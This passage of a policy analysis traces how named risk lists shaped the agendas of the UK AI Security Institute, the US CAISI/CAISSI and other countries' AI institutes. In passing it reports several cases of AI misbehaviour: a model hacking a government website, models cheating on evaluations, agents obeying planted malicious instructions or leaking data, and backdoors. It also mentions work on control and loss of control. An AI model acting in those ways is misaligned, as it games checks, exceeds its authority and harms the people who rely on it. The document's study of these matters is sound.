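Governments then took up much the same vocabulary. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination. The G7 code, published that October, lists the same risks, some in almost identical words, and recital 110 of the AI Act follows the G7 code closely. On the day the G7 published its code, President Biden signed an executive order that imposed reporting duties on developers. Its definition of a dangerous model was based on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control. President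 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's statute lists the same three hazards.

Companies developed their own frameworks over the same months. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, covered catastrophic misuse, chiefly bioweapons, and models that could act and replicate by themselves. OpenAI announced a team for catastrophic risks on 26 October and published its Preparedness Framework in December, with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. These closely match the four that the EU adopted nineteen months later. AISI's founding paper came out between OpenAI's two announcements.

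| Date | Source | Weapons | Cyber | Control or autonomy | Persuasion or manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| October 2023 | G7 code | Yes | Yes | Yes | As disinformation | Yes |
| November 2023 | AISI's founding paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under societal impacts |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
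| December 2024 | EU Code, second draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | EU Code, final | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as an example |

The EU's list largely recorded existing practice. The four compulsory risks are roughly those in recital 110 that also appeared in the companies' frameworks. Governments had named discrimination as a risk, but it dropped out when the drafters relied on the companies' documents.

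"Existing practice" makes this sound more like a consensus between separate bodies than it was. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper, is now AISI's chief technology officer, and her co-author Paul Christiano became head of safety at the US institute. Two other co-authors helped lead the writing of the EU's Code, Yoshua Bengio as chair of one working group and Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of another. Neither led the group on risk assessment, and sharing a paper doesn't prove that anyone brought a list of risks from one body to another. But the overlap makes it hard to treat companies, institutes and lawmakers as having decided independently which dangers matter, because their agreement may reflect the views of the same few dozen people.

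The treatment of manipulation is the best evidence that official texts also influence companies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Three months later the EU kept harmful manipulation in its Code as a compulsory category, so on this point the Code no longer copied OpenAI. In September 2025 Google DeepMind, whose parent company had backed the Code, added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google DeepMind already had researchers working on the subject, and the timing alone can't show that the Code caused the change. Still, this is roughly what early signs of official influence would look like, although it concerns a developer and not an institute.

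### A wider classification

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, sorts risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which the EU defines differently, are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including people's reliance on AI for thinking and companionship.

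Four of those eight topics match the EU's specified risks. The other four are fraud and fake sexual images, ordinary errors, lost jobs, and weakened independence. The last two would be hard to test for before a model's release, because they depend on what millions of people do with it over years. The Chinese framework also covers jobs and emotional dependence, so official texts can include such risks. But a report or guidance document can list many risks because no company has to pass a test on each one.

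The wide classification helps the campaigners for fundamental rights less than they might have expected in 2025. Both the joint letter and CDT's paper on the third draft cited the report's 2025 edition, which had separate sections on bias and privacy, as proof of an international consensus that the Code was ignoring. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate section on either subject.

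## What changed when the UK institute was renamed?

AISI began with a very wide remit. At the launch in November 2023, the UK government said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely event of humanity losing control of AI completely. In the founding paper, the government listed "societal impacts" as one of four areas for early testing, covering psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased output, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. It also suggested that AISI might build tools to check training data for bias. It said that safety and security were both in scope and that it expected the range of topics to grow.

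The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* set a narrower scope for the Bletchley summit. Officials planned to focus the talks on misuse and loss of control, and thought existing international work was better suited to misinformation, bias and mass automation. The document set the agenda for a two-day meeting, so it didn't limit AISI, but it shows that ministers were already inclined to leave bias to others. The founding paper also told AISI to focus on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing.

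### What Peter Kyle announced

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

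In the same press release, Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired AISI and the taskforce before it, said the institute's focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He also thought the change would match what the public expected of such a body, though he gave no evidence for this. He had instructed the institute to test models wherever they came from, whether or not they had been released openly.

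In his letter, Kyle also named two programmes that would deal with bias: his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and its work on "AI assurance", which is supposed to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Neither programme, as Kyle described them, would test the leading models for bias before their release. AISI was well placed to do that because companies gave it early access.

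Kyle's letter still included loss of control. He ended it by citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore this. That contradicts part of the early press coverage. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, had reported that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok".

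### The programme before and after

AISI published its new programme, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the announcement. It has six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skills that could help with medicine or with weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other teams worked on solutions, namely safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they don't).

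The table compares the founding paper with the agenda, the contents of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), and the example research areas on AISI's *About* page in June 2026.

| Hazard | Founding paper, November 2023 | Agenda, May 2025 | Trends report, December 2025 | Example areas, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, details withheld | Yes | Not listed |
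| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other crime | Not listed | Yes | No chapter | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes | Emotional dependence and critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not listed | No chapter | Not listed |

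Bias is the only hazard in the founding paper that appears in none of the three later documents. The 2026 list of examples also leaves out weapons and crime, although crime is the subject of the new team. Work on weapons clearly continued, since AISI published two pieces on biological models that October.

Senior staff also stayed on through the renaming. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. He was still a research director in June 2026. AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so a minister's emphasis on security had not prevented a new team from studying how AI affects society.

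However, that team chose its subjects partly by whether it could measure them. In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* (July 2025), the team said it would focus on serious harms that it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". It chose overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It would also watch a wider group of subjects, including the labour market, education, healthcare and justice.

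In the Trends Report, AISI said it could identify societal impacts closely tied to progress in AI capabilities, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects", although the founding paper had suggested measuring diffuse effects too. So AISI continued its societal work after the renaming but left out some of the hardest parts of the subject. This is some evidence for the measurability claim, though emotional dependence is not easy to measure. The team set the feasibility criterion itself, and it does not appear in Kyle's letter.

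### What the institute published

To check the agendas against AISI's output, the table below counts the posts on its blog. On 26 October 2026 there were 97, 25 from before the announcement and 72 from after it. Each post is counted once, by the main subject of its title and summary. The last row covers posts about AISI itself, its partnerships, general testing methods or several risks at once. The later posts are split at 19 February 2026, about a year after the renaming. Many posts, including the ones on cyberattack, have no date on the page, but the blog lists posts from newest to oldest, so their position shows which period they belong to.

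| Main subject | February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 19 February 2026 | 20 February to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Control, alignment and autonomy | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Fraud and other crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Human influence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wider effects on society | 1 | 3 | 1 |
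| General, or several risks | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 36 | 36 |

Another reader might classify some of these posts differently. The table lists a July 2026 post on models cheating in cyber tests under control, because it concerns how the models behave. It lists a July 2025 post on future crimes under crime, while AISI puts that post under societal resilience. The blog also gives an incomplete picture of the research. In the agenda, AISI said it couldn't publish all its methods and aims because the work was sensitive, and it left out the details of its dual-use science. The table therefore probably understates the work on chemistry and biology more than work in other areas.

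AISI continued to publish research on influence and society after it was renamed, with two posts before the announcement and eight afterwards. It is harder to tell whether these subjects received a smaller share of its attention, because only seven of the earlier posts were mainly about one kind of risk.

Of the 46 later posts about a particular kind of risk, 18 concerned control, alignment and autonomy, and 14 concerned weapons, cyberattack and crime, the hazards Kyle gave as examples of the new focus. The criminal misuse team was the most concrete change he announced, but only three posts were mainly about fraud or other crime.

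The timing of the cyber posts is odd if the new name drove the work. None appeared in the first year, and then nine came out in eight months. AISI had already built more than 80 automated cyber tests by May 2025, and it may have taken a year to turn new work into publications. But AI models also became much better at hacking in 2026, and AISI's posts on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 are each evaluations of a new model. Two of the nine posts came out before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so the announcement can't explain the whole increase.

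No title or summary mentions bias, before or after the announcement. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so a post could discuss bias even if its summary doesn't mention it. Still, bias was not prominent in the institute's published work even when it was officially in scope.

### What came of the work on influence and society

Some of AISI's largest studies were part of its research on human influence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) describes one on political persuasion, which had nearly 77,000 British participants and was published in the journal Science that December. Seven months after Kyle ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, AISI described on its blog another study, of how voters use chatbots to find political information. In 2026 the institute published work on sycophancy, the tendency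 of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks.

The institute also studied people's attachment to chatbots. In the AISI report's survey of 2,028 British people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers also looked at a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. During one outage, people posted about 30 times as often as usual. Many of the posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal. Forum posters are probably keener users than most, so these posts can't show how common the problem is. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about her team's research at AISI, Gausen described longer studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

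The societal resilience research has mostly examined how people use AI. AISI analysed more than 1,000 software tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions on their own. By spring 2026 the institute had extended this kind of analysis to 177,000 agent tools. In February 2026 it described a pilot study of how much AI increased workers' productivity on common tasks, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted the government to keep studying this subject, although productivity on a set of tasks is weak evidence of who will lose a job.

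### The argument over the new name

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was the most prominent critic. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said ministers risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed that they had promised to tackle through AISI. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. In a longer statement, quoted in part in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty of government, but said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

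Birtwistle was right about bias, and the institute's later research has also left out the environment. His wider prediction has held up less well, because AISI went on to study persuasion, emotional dependence and, to a small extent, work, all of which a strict reading of "security" would have excluded.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made a different argument in the same Independent article. He said that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. His concern was public oversight of companies more than any particular hazard, and a research institute with no regulatory power could have had only a limited effect on it.

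AI Now (2025), an American institute that studies the power of the technology industry, was worried about AISI's closeness to the military. It saw AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence. It argued that advanced models could themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. Kyle described the partnership as a way of assessing models' scientific capabilities, which is different from putting them to military use. AISI's published work consists mainly of tests, tools and studies. A 2026 post about how defenders can use AI, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, is the closest to what AI Now feared, but classified work would not appear on the blog.

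Hogarth's reply that the focus had always been security fits AISI's early tests, whose first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyberattack, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. It fits less well with the institute's grants and founding paper. Meyer pointed out that AISI had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it. The founding paper had put safety alongside security.

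Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change is close to the truth if "work" means what AISI was mostly doing, but he did change what it was allowed to do. Although bias was a small part of its published research, it was a whole branch of its official remit, so Kyle and Birtwistle could both describe the decision fairly accurately.

### Did a minister or a list do the steering?

No British statute specified which risks AISI should study, before or after the renaming. The EU's list doesn't easily explain Kyle's decision to exclude bias either, because the draft Code of Practice made discrimination optional only in March, a few weeks later. The two decisions may have had common causes.

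The list of risks in Kyle's letter amounted to a new remit, but its effects were uneven. He named weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and crime got a new team. AISI studied persuasion and emotional dependence even though he mentioned neither, and nothing left the agenda just because he had not listed it. His explicit exclusion of bias had a clearer effect, because bias left the agenda and has not come back.

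Dropping bias counts against the measurability claim, because bias is one of the easier hazards to test. Kyle gave no technical reason for the decision and wrote only that other programmes were dealing with bias. The decision also fits a British preference for handling bias elsewhere that was visible before Bletchley.

Meyer suspected a political motive, writing that Britain seemed to be aligning itself with the Trump administration. That week, both countries had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and the new American government was hostile to diversity programmes. Britain gave its own reasons for not signing, including a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance. The timing makes Meyer's explanation plausible, but no published document confirms it.

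In its May 2025 agenda, AISI said that its programme had evolved with AI capabilities and risks, and with "government and international priorities". The growth in cyber posts is easiest to explain by capabilities and the disappearance of bias as a topic by government priorities, and neither change required a statute.

Ministers have continued to make changes to the institute without legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* records that in July 2026 the prime minister moved AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector adoption of AI. AISI's *AI Security Institute* page still describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and names no particular hazard. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, in a statement that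 stressed cyber and biological threats.

Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October 2026 that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament agrees, British law will address a risk that has been on AISI's agenda since 2023.

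## What changed at the US institute?

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. Only the first name change came with a new written remit.

### The founding aims and the 2025 remit

The institute's first tasks came largely from Biden's executive order of October 2023. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes them as research, evaluation and guidelines. They included guidance on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on watermarking AI-generated content so people can recognise it. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and nonprofits to help with this work.

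Its testing was narrower and concerned national security from early on. In April 2024 the department hired Paul Christiano to design and run tests of models that "pose national security concerns", according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). That November the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government who work on AI's national security risks. The institute and AISI also published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

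Bias had lost ground at the institute before President Trump returned to office, and two writers with opposite politics noted the institute's narrow focus. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 newsletter article, argued that the institute's staff were mostly people worried about catastrophe, while its parent, NIST, was preoccupied with bias and misinformation. The article defended the institute against a belief in Washington that it was trying to make AI "woke", and called for more funding. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, regretted the narrow focus. She had attended NIST's November 2023 workshop to plan the institute, and had asked for every working group to address concerns such as bias. That didn't happen, and the proposed group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security".

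Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Almost all her staff were recent hires on probation, so the whole institute was briefly at risk when the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing such employees. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with consortium members and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

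In June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out the new remit, which gave CAISI six tasks. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

| | Founding aims, 2023–24 | Remit of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make AI safer through research, testing and guidelines | Be industry's main contact in government for testing, and enhance US innovation |
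| Main partners | Companies, universities, unions, nonprofits | AI developers and evaluators; defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Risks | In Biden's order: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control, and deceptive AI-generated content, among others | "Demonstrable" risks to national security; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
| Other countries | Work with other safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

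Three of the six tasks concern foreign AI or foreign rules, a much larger change than anything in the list of weapons risks.

### What does "demonstrable" pick out?

CAISI's second task is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". The word makes more sense if it covers dangers that an evaluator can show in a test, for instance by getting a model to break into a computer set up for the purpose. If he meant harm that has already happened, biosecurity would be an odd example, because nobody had publicly documented a biological attack carried out with AI's help. On the first reading, the remit favours hazards that somebody already knows how to test for, much as the practical criteria in the EU's second draft did.

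But the word can't explain why bias is missing, since biased answers are easy to demonstrate. The first half of the sentence excludes bias by limiting these evaluations to national security. The same limit would exclude most work on emotional dependence or lost jobs, however good the measurements became.

"Such as" leaves the list open, so CAISI's staff could study nuclear weapons, manipulation or loss of control if they could show a danger and connect it to national security. Unlike signatories of the EU's Code, they have no duty to look for further risks. Nuclear and radiological weapons may be absent from the list because the sentence covers only unclassified work, and much of what evaluators would need to test for those weapons is secret.

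The omission of loss of control matters more, because Biden's order had included evasion of human control in its definition of a dangerous model. In June 2025 an official could have left it out as speculative. That became harder to defend in September 2026, when news emerged that the OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. Since a risk can become demonstrable without any change to the text, an institute that followed the wording closely would now have good reason to include loss of control.

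CAISI's remit does include a related danger, "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An evaluator looking for one has much the same problem as an evaluator checking whether an American model conceals its aims, since in both cases the model may behave well throughout the test. The difficulty of measuring hidden behaviour evidently didn't keep it out of the remit for foreign models.

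### What has the institute tested?

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under the agreements announced there, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that give the institute early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

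Only a few of these evaluations are public. The most detailed report on Chinese models, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The institute found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as the American models did. The Action Plan had asked for this kind of test, to see whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

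The table sorts the subjects of five institute publications: the two joint tests, the DeepSeek report, a research blog post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. These are a sample of the institute's published work.

| Subject | Joint tests with AISI, 2024 | Publications since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Both | DeepSeek report |
| Biology | Both | None of the three |
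| Chemistry | Neither | DualChem |
| Software and AI development | Both | Software only, in the DeepSeek report |
| Weak safeguards or hijacked agents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek report |
| Foreign political narratives | Neither | DeepSeek report |
| Models that cheat in tests | Neither | Blog post |
| Discrimination | Neither | None of the three |

The institute did cyber and weapons work in both periods. Its work on political narratives is new, and is evidence against the idea that it measures only what is already easy to measure. Somebody had to decide which claims were state narratives, write questions that would draw them out, and judge the answers. The government asked for this work but not for a study of how models describe different social groups, which could use a similar method.

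In chemistry, too, the priority came before the measurement. The data company Scale AI built DualChem under a research partnership announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. He added that Scale could do the same for any other subject officials cared about.

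DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising materials, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

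Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. A question set can't show this, because no novice takes part. In a list of open problems in AI measurement, NIST warns of this mismatch, such as when people claim a model can reason mathematically but the benchmark measured only its accuracy on maths problems.

The institute has kept working on that problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is its draft guidance on running benchmarks. On 24 November 2026 the institute followed with a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for comment until 22 February.

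### The consortium and its task groups

The consortium, which NIST relaunched in May 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, is the strongest evidence that the agenda is not purely military. By then it had about 280 members. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, one of its six task groups covers chemical and biological security, another will identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, and a third will build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. Two more deal with testing standards and with documentation.

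The sixth, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", shares its name with a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The group will work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses, so that intelligence analysts can use language models. This work is useful, and some of it may apply elsewhere, but protecting analysts from a model's errors is very different from the discrimination research that Oduro wanted from NIST.

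The evaluation methods group matters more, because hazards that no one can measure now could become "demonstrable" if its members find ways to measure them. It is too early to tell whether they will. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST never published records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or results, so outsiders can't compare the new groups with what came before. The consortium is also now named after NIST instead of the institute, and a broad programme at NIST can coexist with a narrow one at CAISSI.

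### A third name, and closer ties to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the two terms cover the same technology for now. Trump said the old term undersold what the systems could do, while the newspaper described the order as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image.

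The order almost certainly explains the name CAISSI. The day after the order, NIST updated its general AI page, which is now titled "Super intelligence", and news agencies were using the institute's new name by 12 October. As of 24 November, NIST had changed "AI" to "SI" throughout the institute's remit but had not otherwise changed the sentence about demonstrable risks.

Five days after the order, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to press accounts summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. The Force may also consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such reports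 could provide evidence on loss of control, but by late November neither the Force nor the year's incidents had changed CAISSI's written remit.

The change in who runs the institute began before the summer's attack on Hugging Face. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. About six months earlier, in April, Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the institute. Also in April, a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials had worried about his past at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, left within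 months.

According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the institute had no permanent leader by November. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems were performing, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. AP wrote that the institute had "stopped publishing its research", but DualChem and the draft on uplift both came out that autumn. AP also found that the institute had kept a low profile as companies disclosed their models' role in cyberattacks. Defenders of the move to the White House told AP that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

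### Remit, administration or China?

The list of named risks explains little of the institute's work on weapons and hacking. Christiano's appointment and the joint tests all came at least five months before Lutnick's statement, so the remit described work the testers were already doing. Tom's Hardware also judged that the institute's core function had stayed "largely the same".

The change of administration explains more of what disappeared. Trump revoked the order behind the watermarking work five months before CAISI had a remit, and NIST had already removed fairness from its consortium agreement. The institute had done little on bias, so its language changed more than its work did. The remit also omits loss of control. That may have ended some tests, or staff may have continued them under another heading. Outsiders can't tell because so few evaluations are public.

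Rivalry with China best explains what the institute added. Half of its tasks concern foreign systems or rules, and the DeepSeek report appeared within four months of the remit. In this case the remit probably did influence the work, by turning a political aim into an assignment, but a government this worried about Chinese AI could have ordered the same work without a published list.

The wording about risks was the same in November 2026 as in June 2025, but over that period the institute's leaders, its reporting line and the amount it published all changed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the beginning of February 2027. If the government then adds loss of control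 to the institute's remit, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the institute's tests have changed to match unless it publishes them.

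## Do institutes elsewhere study the same risks?

The British and American institutes both answer to politicians who wanted more work on national security, so we can learn little from comparing them about whether a list of named risks affects what institutes study. Other governments gave their institutes different instructions. The EU's AI Office works from the four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice, while the institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India have broad mandates. If lists affect research, these bodies should be studying different things.

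### Institutes with broad mandates

Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre lists its initial areas of interest as testing, safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance", and governance. All of these are kinds of work rather than hazards.

Singapore has used that freedom to study how models behave in Asian languages and cultures. In late 2024 its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a public contest in breaking AI models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that more than 350 people took part, in English and regional languages. Three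 months later, Peter Kyle ruled out a focus on bias at the British institute. Singapore held another contest in 2026, this time on whether AI apps leak private data. Singapore AISI reports that people from 14 countries took part and found inadequate protection across languages.

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have also jointly tested AI agents for leaks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee from a predecessor's files. They studied leaks because recent research on agents had concentrated on dangerous capabilities and deliberate misuse, although an agent can also leak secrets when the user's request is innocent. None of the three agents did every task both correctly and safely. Some finished the job but opened records they didn't need or sent information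 to the wrong people.

An agent that never manages to send an email can't leak anything in it, so Baek and colleagues left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately. They also wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and made them as factual as they could, preferring "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (API keys are passwords for software) to a criterion about "sensitive information" in general. An automated grader can judge the narrow version more reliably, but an email that revealed a colleague's illness would pass it unless another criterion covered health. So measurability shaped this test too, although no official list had determined what the two institutes would study.

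South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute to protect people's lives, safety and property from AI's dangers and to maintain trust in the technology. This mandate is broad enough to cover both data leaks and bioweapons. Japan's institute, part of a public agency for information technology, published a guide to evaluating AI in September 2024. The guide's checks include fairness, privacy, toxic output, disinformation and security.

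Canada's institute runs some projects that the government directs and others that academics propose, so academics choose some of the risks it studies. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The government's earlier grants for "safe and trusted" AI funded work on subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy and removing learned data from models. Grant subjects are weaker evidence than published tests, because a project can change or fail, but they show what officials thought worth funding.

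### The regulator with a list

The AI Office is the least free to ignore a codified list of risks. Its contracts for outside help with testing are organised around the four compulsory risks, plus a heading for social risks. This is the strongest sign outside Britain and the United States that such lists steer a body's work, though it reflects the Office's duties as a regulator more than its research interests.

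Even so, the Office contributed to an international test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, neither of which is on the compulsory list. The European Commission said the test had two "priority risk areas", with fraud and leaks together as one and cybersecurity as the other.

The differences between countries are therefore in the direction the steering claim predicts, but the mandates may not have caused them. Singapore has four official languages and relies heavily on models built abroad. Its government would have good reason to check how those models handle Malay or Tamil regardless of the institute's mandate, and it had no obvious reason to write a mandate about weapons. An institute without the early access and security ties of the British and American ones can also contribute more by testing products already on sale, where stereotypes and leaks are easy to find.

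### What the institutes test together

The international network of institutes ran three joint exercises in its first year. None of them covered biological or chemical weapons, manipulation, or loss of control.

| Results published | Subjects | Who led | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | Public benchmarks |
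| February 2025 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; cyberattack | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyberattack | Existing benchmarks, one of them internal to France |
| July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; cyberattack | Singapore; UK for cyberattack | For fraud and leaks, public datasets and ten new Kenyan tasks |

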